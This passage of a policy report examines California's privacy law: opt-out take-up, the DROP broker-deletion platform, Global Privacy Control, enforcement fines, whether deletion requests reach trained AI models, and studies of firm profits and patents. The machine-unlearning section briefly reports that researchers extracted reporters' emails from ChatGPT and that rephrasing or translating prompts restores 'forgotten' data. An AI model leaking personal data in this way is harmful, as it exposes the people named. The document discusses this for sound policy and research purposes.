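These rates can be consistent with the survey in which 63% of Californians said they had asked at least one business not to sell their data. A person who has opted out once in several years counts fully towards the 63% but hardly affects the rate on a typical site.

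Data brokers report to the state how many requests they receive. Van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) added up the reports for 2024 in *Let My Data Go* and found 58 million deletion requests, 99 million opt-outs and 4 million requests to see data. The deletion requests outnumber California's residents, so many must come from the same people or from automatic systems. One location-data company, Cuebiq, received 26 million of the deletion requests. It told Bloomberg Government that its total included choices people made in advertising settings and opt-outs passed on by its partners. A quarter of brokers received no deletion requests, and another 130 received fewer than 100. The law may therefore noticeably shrink the supply of location data while leaving many other brokers' files almost unchanged.

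### One request to every data broker

The Agency opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) in January 2026 under the Delete Act. This state website passes a user's single request to every registered broker. Users confirm that they live in California and enter details such as their name, date of birth and email address. Brokers have had to collect and process these requests since 1 August 2026.

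About 242,000 people had signed up for DROP by 27 February, 18,000 of them in the first two days, according to White's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports that the total passed 300,000 by early June, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* later put it at 345,000. In PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*, a member of the Agency's board says 35 million Californians use the internet, so about 1% of them have signed up.

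Sign-ups have also slowed, from an average of about 4,200 a day until late February to roughly 600 a day from then until early June, even though the Agency had $7.9 million to spend on publicity. Jason Bier, a lawyer at the data broker Adstra, told Bloomberg Government that he saw a "disconnect between what regulators think consumers want and what consumers really want". Low take-up could equally mean that most people have never heard of the platform or of the brokers.

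Even 1% of internet users can generate many requests this way. If all 345,000 requests go to each of the 581 brokers registered in June, the brokers will receive about 200 million, more than three times the deletion requests they reported for 2024. Brokers will have nothing to delete for many of these requests, because no broker has a file on everyone.

A broker that buys a person's data again after deleting it under a DROP request must delete it again in the next cycle, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*. The broker can keep data covered by a legal exemption but must tell the Agency which exemption it relied on. The penalty for ignoring a request is $200 a day, so a broker that held data on all 345,000 people and did nothing for 30 days would in theory owe $2.07 billion.

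Nobody has yet shown how well the platform works. Brokers get up to 45 days to collect a request and another 45 to act on it, so they did not have to complete the first requests until about the end of October. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, began recruiting readers in June to test whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026).

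### How brokers answered two invented people

The best evidence on brokers' behaviour comes from before DROP took effect, when people had to contact each broker separately. Between October and December 2025, van Kempen and colleagues tried to reach all 535 brokers then on the state register. They invented two Californians, partly so that brokers would not recognise the researchers' names. One asked for deletion and the other opted out of the sale of their data.

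The researchers submitted 322 deletion requests and 358 opt-outs. Many of the other attempts failed because a form did not work or because the broker wanted information that they could not or would not invent, such as a Social Security number.

Only 97 brokers, 30% of those that received a deletion request, reported what they had done with it, although the regulations require an answer. The regulations also forbid asking for proof of identity before accepting an opt-out, but 22% of brokers did so. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people. Another broker's confirmation of a deletion included a sample of its records, with information about real people.

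The 70% of brokers that did not answer may not all be ignoring deletion requests. Some show a confirmation page when someone submits a form and may regard that as their answer. The two Californians in the test did not exist, so the brokers had nothing to delete. Even so, 2.5% gave a wrong answer, such as saying that they had deleted the data. The test shows that brokers communicate badly and often break the rules on identity checks, but it cannot measure how much data they remove.

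It does measure the effort involved well. The two students who sent the requests needed about 20 hours for the opt-outs and 25 for the deletions, whereas a DROP request takes less than ten minutes.

### Whether websites offer an opt-out

Charatan measured how website opt-outs changed when the CPRA replaced the 2018 act's rules. A program visited 25,000 popular sites every month from November 2022 to November 2023, from servers in California. It looked for an opt-out link on each homepage and loaded the page with and without an opt-out preference signal. It then checked whether the signal changed the US Privacy String, a four-character code that advertising companies read to see whether a visitor has opted out.

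More sites responded to the signal as the year went on, but 24% of the sites that had offered a link before the CPRA took effect no longer offered any way to opt out. Charatan attributes this to the CPRA's higher record-count threshold, which exempted smaller businesses from the law. That is plausible, but the program did not check which sites the law covered. Some sites may have stopped complying, and others may have replaced the link with the signal, as the CPRA allows, without using the code that the program could read.

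*Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) used data on each business to check whether the law covered it. The study examined 1,016 sites twice a month from January to July 2023, visiting them from five states. By the end, 349 of the 496 sites that the law probably covered (70%) had an opt-out link. Fewer than 30% of the sites without one said that they did not sell personal information. Some of the rest put the opt-out inside a privacy policy or offered it only offline, and others did not mention it.

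An opt-out link may also be hard to find or may not work. More than 40% of the links in the study broke the rules on wording, position or appearance. Researchers later went through the whole opt-out process on 330 sites, and nearly 30% of their requests failed, according to the review of earlier work in *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026).

The law seems to affect people outside California. Most sites with a link showed it in all five states, including Illinois, which had no comparable law.

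Dawoud and colleagues compared 602 websites that the law covers with 396 that it exempts. They used a language model to label the privacy policies, and its labels matched their own 97% of the time in a sample of 100 policies. Among covered sites, 77% of policies explained how to opt out, compared with 57% among exempt sites.

Covered businesses tend to be larger, which could explain part of this gap. But the figure was only 46% for large nonprofits and government agencies, which are exempt regardless of size, so the law probably leads businesses to tell people about their rights. This comparison probably overstates the effect, though, because an organisation that does not sell data has little reason to explain how to stop its sale.

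### What changes when a browser sends the signal

An opt-out preference signal lets people opt out without looking for links. The main one is Global Privacy Control (GPC). A browser with GPC switched on adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its request for each web page, and a business that sells or shares data has to treat this as an opt-out.

How much the signal covers depends on whether the site knows who is visiting. Suppose Ana visits the furniture chain's site without logging in. The chain has to stop selling what it records about her browser, but it can keep selling the purchase history in her account if it cannot connect the browser to the account. If she logs in, the signal also covers her account data and any offline sale of her data. These rules are based on examples in CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026).

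The draft also covers loyalty schemes that require members to allow the sale of their data. If Ana belongs to one, the chain can ask her to confirm that she wants to leave it. Unless she does, the chain can ignore the signal for that scheme. A retailer with a popular scheme could therefore keep selling many of the records it values most.

The opt-out also has to reach the advertising and analytics companies that work with the website. *Explaining opt-out signal* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the browser's message stops at the first server, so the site must translate it into a code for advertising exchanges. An audit by Aziz and colleagues, cited by Dawoud and colleagues, found that 90% of advertising and analytics domains never read the opt-out code then in use.

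Dawoud and colleagues tested how the signal affects cookies, the small files that let a site or an advertiser recognise a browser. They visited 915 sites in mid-2025, browsing from California with different privacy settings, and counted "targeting" cookies, which advertisers use to track people.

| | Covered sites | Exempt sites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy explains how to opt out | 77% | 57% |
| Policy says that the site honours GPC | 29% | 13% |
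| Median number of targeting cookies | 3 | 3 |
| Fall in targeting cookies with GPC | 55% | 56% |
| Fall with Do Not Track, a voluntary signal | 34% | 44% |
| Fall with an ad blocker | 83% | 93% |

The Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal more than halves targeting cookies, but it works just as well on sites that aren't legally required to obey it. One likely reason is that both groups of sites rely on the same advertising companies. Ten scripts, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, set 58% of the targeting cookies that came from outside scripts. If those companies respond to GPC everywhere because California requires it, the law also reduces tracking on exempt sites, and comparing the two groups hides that effect.

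Some sites also claim to honour the GPC signal but appear not to. Dawoud and colleagues report that 39% of sites making this claim set as many targeting cookies with the signal as without it. That figure excludes sites that had no targeting cookies on one of the two visits, including any where the signal stopped all such cookies. Including those sites lowers the share to 28% (43 of 151). Even these 43 sites may be complying, because the law restricts selling and sharing data rather than setting cookies.

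### The browser setting due in 2027

Few people send an opt-out signal because few browsers have offered one. Brave and DuckDuckGo send Global Privacy Control (GPC) automatically, and Firefox includes it as a setting, but Chrome users have had to install an extension. In The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), Nick Doty, a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says such extensions "aren't very widely used."

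Governor Newsom signed the Opt Me Out Act in October 2025. It requires every browser to offer the setting from January 2027, which will bring it to Chrome, Safari and Edge. Browser makers will probably offer it across the country, since limiting it to Californians would be extra work. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also covered mobile operating systems.

People will still have to switch the setting on, but doing so once will cover every site they visit. If 12.2% of people did so, the share who opted out through a banner in O'Connor's study, and the signal cut their targeting cookies by 55%, the total number of targeting cookies would fall by about 7%. If half of all people switched it on, the total would fall by about 28%. Charatan cites a survey in which most people said they would use GPC if their browser had it, though many may never open the settings menu.

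A browser that turned the signal on by default could opt out nearly all its users. In *Development of Opt-Out Preference Signal regulations* (2025), the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group, asked the Agency to ensure that signals "represent authentic consumer choices".

On 4 December 2026 the Agency began formal rulemaking on opt-out signals, with comments due by 20 January 2027. CalPrivacy (2026) says the rules would name Global Privacy Control (GPC) and require a business to honour a signal before loading any tracking technology used for sales. The draft also requires sites to show whether they have processed the signal. In an experiment with 775 people, Charatan found that removing a clearly visible notice like this made participants less aware of whether a site sold their data.

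### What the enforcers have punished

Fines have become larger and more frequent. In the Attorney General's first well-known case, in 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million for selling data without disclosing it and for ignoring Global Privacy Control (GPC) signals. In October 2026 the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million because its app gave users no way to opt out of the sale of their data, and it must now add one, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

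The Agency's board decides its own cases separately. Two of its publications, Anderson and McCulloh (2026), in *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, and CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), together name nine companies that have faced decisions under the CCPA:

| Company | Decision | Subject of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | March 2025 | Demanding too much information; unequal privacy choices |
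| Todd Snyder | May 2025 | Demanding too much information; not processing opt-outs |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | Ignoring GPC |
| Ford | February 2026 | Verifying identity for opt-outs |
| PlayOn Sports | February 2026 | No adequate opt-out; ignoring GPC |
| LocateSmarter | August 2026 | Demanding unnecessary information for opt-outs |
| FedEx | November 2026 | CCPA violations and a $2.975 million fine |
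| Hertz | November 2026 | Ignoring signals; making opt-outs difficult |
| Filson | November 2026 | Selling and sharing device data with advertising companies |

None of the nine case descriptions mentions automated decisions or discrimination, and nearly all of the cases concern whether people could opt out. The state's case closest to an algorithmic decision was against General Motors, which had driving data that brokers wanted for rating drivers. Prosecutors settled that case with the company instead of taking it to the board. Businesses do not have to follow the rules on automated decisions until January 2027, so the board could not yet have enforced them. But it could have used the older purpose limits against a business that fed customers' data into a scoring system they did not expect.

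Much of the board's other work concerns brokers that fail to register. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists 12 companies between August 2025 and August 2026, eight of them in cases brought only under the Delete Act. The fines in these cases can be small. A Virginia broker that registered late paid $36,400, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*.

The orders attached to recent fines may matter more than the money. Hertz has to test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices, and review each new tracking tool before using it. Filson, a clothing retailer, paid only $217,987 after showing that it could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine. But it must stop selling data from its customers' devices to advertising companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies.

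Enforcers can examine only a small share of the roughly 52,000 businesses that the law covers. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has urged state regulators to work together against companies that selectively ignore opt-outs, as Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion* reports. The Agency's staff want clearer rules so that they don't have to rely only on individual cases. Anderson and McCulloh recommend explicitly banning tactics such as hiding privacy pages from search engines and making people solve several picture puzzles. They also propose a standard web form that would let a person use all her CCPA rights with one request.

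### Whether the law is too little used to matter

These figures suggest that all four views may overestimate the law's effect. If hardly anyone opts out and many businesses ignore those who do, the law can't deprive AI developers of much data or protect many people from unfair decisions. Tran and colleagues warn that the rights become "illusory" if companies do not honour them.

The evidence that the law has only a small effect is strongest for the amount of training data available. The random error in a model's estimates is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so losing a random 1% of records increases the error by only 0.5%, and losing 12% increases it by about 7%. Most developers would not notice the first loss and could make up for the second by collecting data for a little longer. However, even a small number of opt-outs can skew a model if some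 groups opt out more than others, and a deletion request may not affect a model that a business has already trained.

Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on how many people make requests, so a business spends more per protected customer when few people make them.

How much the law protects people depends on whether they have to act. A single opt-out can change a decision about one person, as it could have for Ana, but the roughly 1% of internet users on DROP are too few to change how lenders or employers treat a whole group. A purpose limit can protect everyone whose data a business misuses. The General Motors case covered hundreds of thousands of Californians, comparable to the total number of DROP sign-ups, and none of them had to file a request.

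The number of requests is an even weaker measure of whether the law makes people share more data, because a right can reassure people who never use it.

These studies count requests, links, answers or cookies, but don't measure how much personal information businesses hold or how much of it they use to train models. The figures would omit a retailer that stopped buying location data in 2020 to avoid the trouble of complying, even though the law would have changed that retailer's data more than thousands of opt-outs could.

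## Whether deletion reaches a trained model

Deleting a person's rows from its databases costs a business little, but the business may already have trained a model on those rows. If the deletion request covers the model too, the business might have to retrain it, which costs millions of dollars for the largest models. California amended the CCPA on this point in 2024 but left open the main question of whether a deletion request covers a trained model.

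### What AB 1008 changed

Assembly Bill 1008 began as a conservation bill, but in June 2024 its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replaced the text with an amendment to the CCPA's definition of personal information. Under her first version, personal information could exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised the dispute. Industry groups objected that weights are only numbers, from which nobody could extract one person's data to answer a request. Bauer-Kahan replied that language models can recite long passages of their training data, much as a .zip file holds compressed documents. A business could in principle compress customer records into a model and pass it to a buyer, and she wanted the CCPA to treat that like handing over a spreadsheet.

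She compromised on the wording, and since 1 January 2025 the definition has covered "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". She also dropped a clause that would have stopped data scraped from websites from counting as public. Much of the text used to train language models therefore stays outside the CCPA, though records that hackers stole and posted online are probably covered.

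Under AB 1008, personal information remains personal when it enters an AI system. If a chatbot can give out a private address, its developer cannot refuse a request by arguing that the chatbot stores only numbers. Mahoney (2024), the Agency's deputy director for policy, told its board that people can ask to see, correct or delete such information and to stop its sale. Her memo cites researchers at Indiana University who got ChatGPT to output the names and email addresses of *New York Times* reporters. She considered the bill a restatement of existing law. She did not explain how a business should delete anything from a model.

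CCIA (2024), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that it would create uncertainty where none had existed. Some uncertainty did follow because, as Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, the statute refers to AI "systems" without defining them. A system includes the filters around a model, so a developer might comply by blocking certain outputs and leaving the weights alone. An analysis written for the Assembly's final vote supports that reading, since it suggests filtering inputs and outputs as one way to comply. The other three ways it suggests are leaving the person's data out of training, training the model further so that it stops producing the data, and altering the weights directly. A court may consult such an analysis but does not have to follow it.

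European regulators have also considered whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal information, because training turns text into abstract mathematical relationships. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view that December. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data.

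AB 1008 is hard to apply to a credit-scoring model. Suppose a company trained the formula from the start of this report, z = −3 + 2d + 0.3b, on shop purchases, which the exemption for financial data does not cover. The model consists of three numbers and cannot output anyone's purchases. It outputs a default risk for each applicant, and the CCPA counts inferences as personal information, so the system fits the new wording. But that output concerns the applicant, not the 50,000 people in the training data. If one of those people asks for deletion, the company can remove her row from its files, but none of the three numbers is specific to her. Her right to deletion probably goes no further, though neither the Agency nor a court appears to have decided the point.

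### Training again without the record

The surest way to remove a record from a model is to delete the record from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers judge other methods of "machine unlearning" by how close they come to this. By the usual definition, unlearning succeeds when the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026, *Position*).

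The definition is statistical because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data produce different weights. Nobody can therefore prove a deletion by inspecting the weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, argue that the proof must come from the training process. A business can show that a record did not influence the new model by showing that it trained the model without that record.

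The simplest models don't need retraining to remove one person's data. Suppose a shop's model is the average spending of 50,000 customers, $400, and Ana, who spent $900, asks for deletion. The shop subtracts her $900 from the total of $20 million and divides by 49,999, which gives $399.99. The shop couldn't subtract Ana's data from a neural network this way, because each adjustment to the network's weights depends on all the adjustments before it.

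Retraining is much harder for some models than others. An ordinary computer can fit the three-number credit model to 50,000 rows in seconds, and a company that updates its model every month can leave deleted rows out of the next update. Fully removing data from a large language model is computationally infeasible, according to *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025).

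### Splitting the data into parts

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the work of retraining by dividing the training data into separate parts and training a small model on each. The business combines their predictions by vote. When someone asks for deletion, the business retrains only the model whose part contained her record. With 20 equal parts, this takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining on all the data. The business can reduce the work further by adding each part's data in slices and storing a copy of the weights before each slice. It can then restart from the copy stored just before the slice that contained her record.

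The saving shrinks when many requests arrive together. If they fall at random among 20 parts, 8 requests affect about a third of the parts and 60 requests affect 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 parts of 50 slices each:

| Training data | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
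| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Accuracy falls because each small model learns from less data, which matters more for harder tasks. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about 2 points, but that starting model must not have been trained on the person's data either.

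This method gives the same proof of deletion as full retraining, as long as the business knows which part held each record. But the business must split the data before the first training run, and it gains little if deletion requests are frequent. A retailer with a few requests a month could use the method, but a company whose chatbot has millions of users would soon receive requests affecting every part.

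### Changing the weights directly

Approximate unlearning alters the model's existing weights instead of retraining it. A common method reverses the usual training process, adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the records to be forgotten. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on other records so that the model does not get worse at everything else.

For some simple models, including regularised versions of logistic regression, mathematicians can prove how close the altered model comes to one retrained without the deleted data. The usual guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is practically zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under either model than under the other (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105). Such proofs generally do not extend to large neural networks. Qu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Unlearn*, add that an outsider who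 sees only a model's outputs can hardly tell whether any unlearning took place.

In tests, language models regained much of the "forgotten" material. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied ten unlearning methods to two open models with 6 and 7 billion weights. In one set of tests, the material to forget was scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, one model predicted this material with 78.9% accuracy. One version of the error-raising method lowered that to between 66% and 71%, depending on how strongly the researchers applied it. When they trained the model on the same material again, accuracy returned to about 77%.

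That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had never seen the material would also improve after training on it. Xu and colleagues have better evidence from other runs, in which brief training on different data also restored what the models had lost, though more slowly. This suggests that unlearning had hidden the information without erasing it.

Xu and colleagues also sent the models up to 100 deletion requests one after another, which is closer to how requests reach a business. Strong settings permanently damaged the models' performance on everything, including data nobody had asked to delete. They found only one case that looked like lasting, targeted erasure.

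Many published success rates are also too high. Yoon and colleagues explain that most tests assume a model has forgotten something if it doesn't give the right answer. A model that refuses every question about a person gets a perfect score, although a properly retrained model might still answer some of them partly right. Rephrasing the question or asking it in another language often brings the answer back. Deleting all the information about a person is harder still. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, interprets the CCPA as requiring that nobody can reconstruct the person from linked evidence left in the model. A model that no longer connects Ana's name with her address might still connect her photograph with it.

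The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that current solutions are immature. A developer who relies on these methods today can show that a model no longer gives certain answers to certain questions, but not that the data is gone from the model.

### Blocking the output

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that removes Ana's address from the model's answers. This is cheap and quick, but testing shows only that the filter works on the prompts somebody tried. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

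Francis and colleagues note another drawback, which is that the developer has to keep some of Ana's information in order to recognise it. The suppression lists that SB 923 allows might cover what it keeps, although the Agency presents them only as a safeguard against repurchased data.

### When the model can work the fact out

Even perfect removal of a person's data might not achieve what they wanted. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting data from a model is unlike deleting it from a database, because a model also learns patterns that many records share. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws very similar ones.

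The same applies to facts about people. Suppose the broker that labelled Ana as having a "stretched budget" deletes the label and retrains its model without her records. The model can still learn from thousands of other people that customers with her address and browsing history tend to be short of money. If the broker obtains her address and browsing history again, the model will produce the same label. The deletion still meets the standard definition, because a model that never saw her records would also produce that label.

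Deleting a training record rarely protects the person who requests it from an unfavourable decision. Deletion helps more when a model has memorised something it could not have predicted from other data, such as a telephone number.

### What developers and regulators have done

Developers mostly offer to block outputs or to stop using data in future. OpenAI has a form headed "Remove your personal data from ChatGPT model outputs", which is a narrower offer than removing the data from the model. When Anthropic asked users in August 2025 to let it train on their conversations, it said they could change their minds later, but their data would stay in models already trained.

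Finding out what data a developer holds can also be difficult. In 2024, researchers at UCLA Law requested their own data from prominent generative-AI companies and concluded that the companies were failing to meet the CCPA's disclosure duties. Amazon, for example, referred them to its privacy policy and general account pages and disclosed nothing about training.

The California Privacy Protection Agency has given little guidance. In its 2025 rulemaking, it decided that AB 1008 did not affect the substance of its new rules, and it dropped draft provisions on making sure that deleted information stays deleted. An earlier draft would also have let people opt out of the use of their data to train automated decisionmaking technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* recommended that opt-outs received after training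 has begun should not force a business to retrain. The final rules contain no such opt-out, so the Agency never had to decide whether one would require retraining. None of its nine published cases against businesses appears to concern a trained model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has gone much further against companies that obtained or used data improperly. It alleged that Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had misled customers about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Its 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid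 accepted a similar order in 2023, after the FTC alleged that its facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

Those FTC orders avoid the technical problem, because a company that destroys a whole model does not have to find one person's data in it. They are also penalties for breaking the law, so they don't require a company that collected its data lawfully to destroy anything when it receives a deletion request.

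### The cost for developers today

For now, deletion is a small expense for most AI developers. If their models are small, they can leave the deleted rows out of the next update. Developers of large language models can filter outputs instead, and much of their training data is exempt.

A stricter reading of AB 1008 would change this for the largest models. Suppose one costs $50 million to train. A business has 45 days to answer a deletion request and can extend that to 90, so a developer that saved up its requests and retrained every 90 days would spend about $200 million a year. In a little over two years, it would spend as much as the Agency expects all businesses to spend on the ADMT rules over ten years. Francis and colleagues add that if a model contains personal information, a company that buys or licenses it would take on the same duties as if it had bought a large database of personal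 information.

Regulators have not adopted that reading, and it would be hard to defend while filtering is acceptable under the Assembly's own analysis. But a developer that plans to sell a model for years has to allow for the possibility that regulators will adopt it. The risk is greatest for developers that train on their users' private conversations, because the exemption for public data does not cover those conversations.

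## What happened to AI firms and patents after the law

If the CCPA makes data-driven AI costlier, companies that depend on personal data should have earned or invented less after it took effect. Economists have looked for this in profits, patents, share prices and shopping records. Most found some harm, and some found that the law mainly hurt companies with little data of their own. But the law took effect about two months before the pandemic closed much of the American economy, so its effects are hard to separate from the pandemic's.

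### Why firms that buy data should lose most

Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2022), in *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data*, model an economy in which data makes workers more productive. A firm's output is

Y = D^α × l^(1−α)

where l is the firm's labour, D is its data, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how heavily it relies on data. In their simulations, α is 0.2 for ordinary firms and 0.4 for "sophisticated" ones. If both kinds lose 10% of their data and keep the same staff, output falls by 2.1% at an ordinary firm and 4.1% at a sophisticated one.

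A firm can collect data from its own customers or buy it. In the model, the law causes some of the data to be lost between seller and buyer. This loss represents all the legal and practical obstacles that a privacy law creates for trade in data. If 20% is lost, a buyer that pays $1 per record spends $1.25 on each record it can use.

Buyers bear most of this extra cost because they have no good substitute for the data. A furniture chain with five million customers can study its own sales more closely, but a start-up with 5,000 customers that trains a model to recommend furniture has to keep buying data at the higher price. Firms that need a lot of data but have few customers therefore lose the largest share of their profits. All other firms lose something too, because less data reaches the firms that would make the best use of it.

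If a law makes it harder for firms to collect data from their own customers, sophisticated firms lose the most, but large and small firms lose about equally. The CCPA restricts both the collection of data and trade in it. Its opt-out right applies only to trade, so the model predicts that this right will favour firms that already have many customers.

### Profits at companies with voice apps

Canayaz and colleagues tested the prediction on companies that offer apps, called skills, for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. A skill might let people order food or check a bank balance by speaking, and its maker can use what they say to build customer profiles. The researchers collected all 27,614 skills listed in the United States between January 2017 and February 2022, which came from 15,642 makers.

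The results are based on far fewer companies because the researchers had profit figures only for companies listed on a stock exchange, and they matched the skills to just 381 of those. They compared the ones that had active skills by the end of 2017 with listed companies in the same industries that had none. The comparison covers 1,586 companies over 19 quarters, or 30,134 observations.

The researchers measured profitability by return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what a company owns. After the law, the return at companies with skills was 1.59 percentage points lower than at their peers, or $1.59 million less profit for every $100 million in assets. The gap was wider at companies whose skills had no customer ratings or reviews. The researchers assumed these companies had little customer data of their own.

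| Companies with skills | Change in return on assets | Change after adjusting for size, debt and age |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.59 points | not given |
| No reviews | −2.08 points | −0.97 points (could be chance) |
| No ratings | −2.87 points | −1.66 points |

The adjusted figures are less than 60% of the originals, so differences in size, debt and age probably account for much of the gap.

Ratings are also a poor measure of how much data a company has. A bank with ten million customers and a little-used skill counts as having hardly any data. With unrated companies counted as zero, the average rating in the sample was 0.02 stars and the standard deviation was 0.24, which implies that only about a dozen of the 1,586 companies had a rating. The estimated difference between data-rich and data-poor companies depends on those few. Canayaz and colleagues found the same difference with a second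 method, which uses machine learning to adjust for more company characteristics, but that method relies on the same ratings.

The estimates also imply that companies with more than 2.6 stars gained from the law, whereas in the model everyone loses. Perhaps they took business from weaker rivals. But companies with popular voice apps may instead have done well because people were stuck at home.

The fall in profits was clearest after January 2020, so the pandemic is the main rival explanation. The study compared companies within the same industry and quarter, which removed any shock that hit a whole industry, such as the closure of restaurants. This did not remove differences within an industry. For example, if retailers with voice apps also had more physical shops than their competitors, lockdowns would have hurt them more.

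The number of opt-outs also looks too small to explain the result. Canayaz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 1% to 5% of consumers opted out of data sales. The loss of 1.59 points is more than a quarter of the median company's return of 5.63%. They reply that many companies stopped selling data in anticipation of the law, which would have cut the supply even if no consumers had opted out. That is plausible, but they had no figures on how much data any company in the sample bought before or after the law.

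The August 2022 working paper appears to be the latest version. An earlier one, *Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data* (2021), covered 11,436 firms and put more emphasis on the winners, whose products got better ratings and collected more customer data after the law. The study is suggestive evidence that the CCPA shifted profits towards companies with their own data, but weak evidence for the size of the shift. It does not measure innovation, and most skill makers use Amazon's voice technology rather than develop AI.

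### Fewer patents in data processing

Patents are a more direct measure of invention. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Innovation*, a preliminary report published by the London School of Economics, Klausing expected the law to encourage the invention of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let companies learn from data while exposing less of it. One example is federated learning, which trains a model across many people's devices without gathering their data in one place.

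Klausing used a difference-in-differences design to compare monthly patent counts in about 2,000 American counties from April 2017 to September 2023. One count covered a broad class called "electric digital data processing", and the other covered patents that mention privacy-enhancing technologies. Both fell after the law in the counties it affected. The coefficients, on a logarithmic scale, were −0.142 for data processing and −0.038 for privacy-enhancing technologies, or falls of about 13% and 4% in a county with many patents.

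The law also applies to companies outside California that handle many Californians' data, so it is hard to say which counties it affected. Klausing treated Californian counties as fully affected and other counties as partly affected if companies there had branches in California. If three of the ten patenting companies in a Texan county had one, the county would count as 30% affected. This is a sensible correction, but a company can have millions of Californian customers without a branch in the state. Counting such companies as unaffected would make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

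Delays in publishing patent applications could make the effect look larger. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, so the data Klausing collected in September 2023 would miss most applications filed since early 2022. Because some counties have no patents in some months, researchers usually add one to each count before taking logarithms, and the missing applications then lower the figures more in counties with many patents. If half of the recent patents are missing, the adjusted figure falls by 0.68 in a county that normally has 100 patents a month but by only 0.29 in a county that normally has one. The counties affected by the law include Silicon Valley and other places where large companies operate, so they would show a steeper fall even if the law had done nothing.

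Counting granted patents instead would avoid the missing applications, but patents usually take two years or more to grant, so many of those granted in 2021 cover inventions from before the law took effect. Klausing refers to patents both as "filed" and as "registered", so it is unclear which date the count uses.

The number of patents in the data-processing class does not accurately measure AI invention, because the class includes file systems, touchscreens and ways of detecting computer errors but excludes most patents on neural networks. Patent figures also leave out the many methods that AI companies keep secret or publish as research papers.

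In *Privacy Regulation and Data Processing Innovation*, Klausing and Cheng (2025) again found a significant decline in data-processing patents, including privacy-enhancing ones. They also found that innovation became more concentrated in areas with an established IT sector. Missing applications are less of a concern in this version if they used more recent patent records.

The decline in privacy-enhancing patents counts against the hope, shared by the Agency, that regulation would prompt companies to invent new privacy technology. Klausing suggests that companies may have bought privacy tools instead of developing them, or moved towards products that need less data. Either response would lower the number of patents without necessarily making the companies less innovative.

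### What investors expected

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a law that threatens those profits should push prices down when it passes. In *Does consumer privacy act influence firm performance in the retail industry?*, Patel, Oghazi and Arunachalam (2023) found no meaningful change in retailers' share prices on 28 June 2018, the day the governor signed the act. Shares of retailers with more intangible assets, such as brands and software, gained value. Traffic to retailers' websites did not change meaningfully when the law took effect in 2020.

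This result is limited evidence that the act would cost firms little, because the act replaced Mactaggart's ballot initiative, which investors already knew about. If they expected the initiative to pass and thought the act was no worse, prices would not have fallen even if both were expensive.

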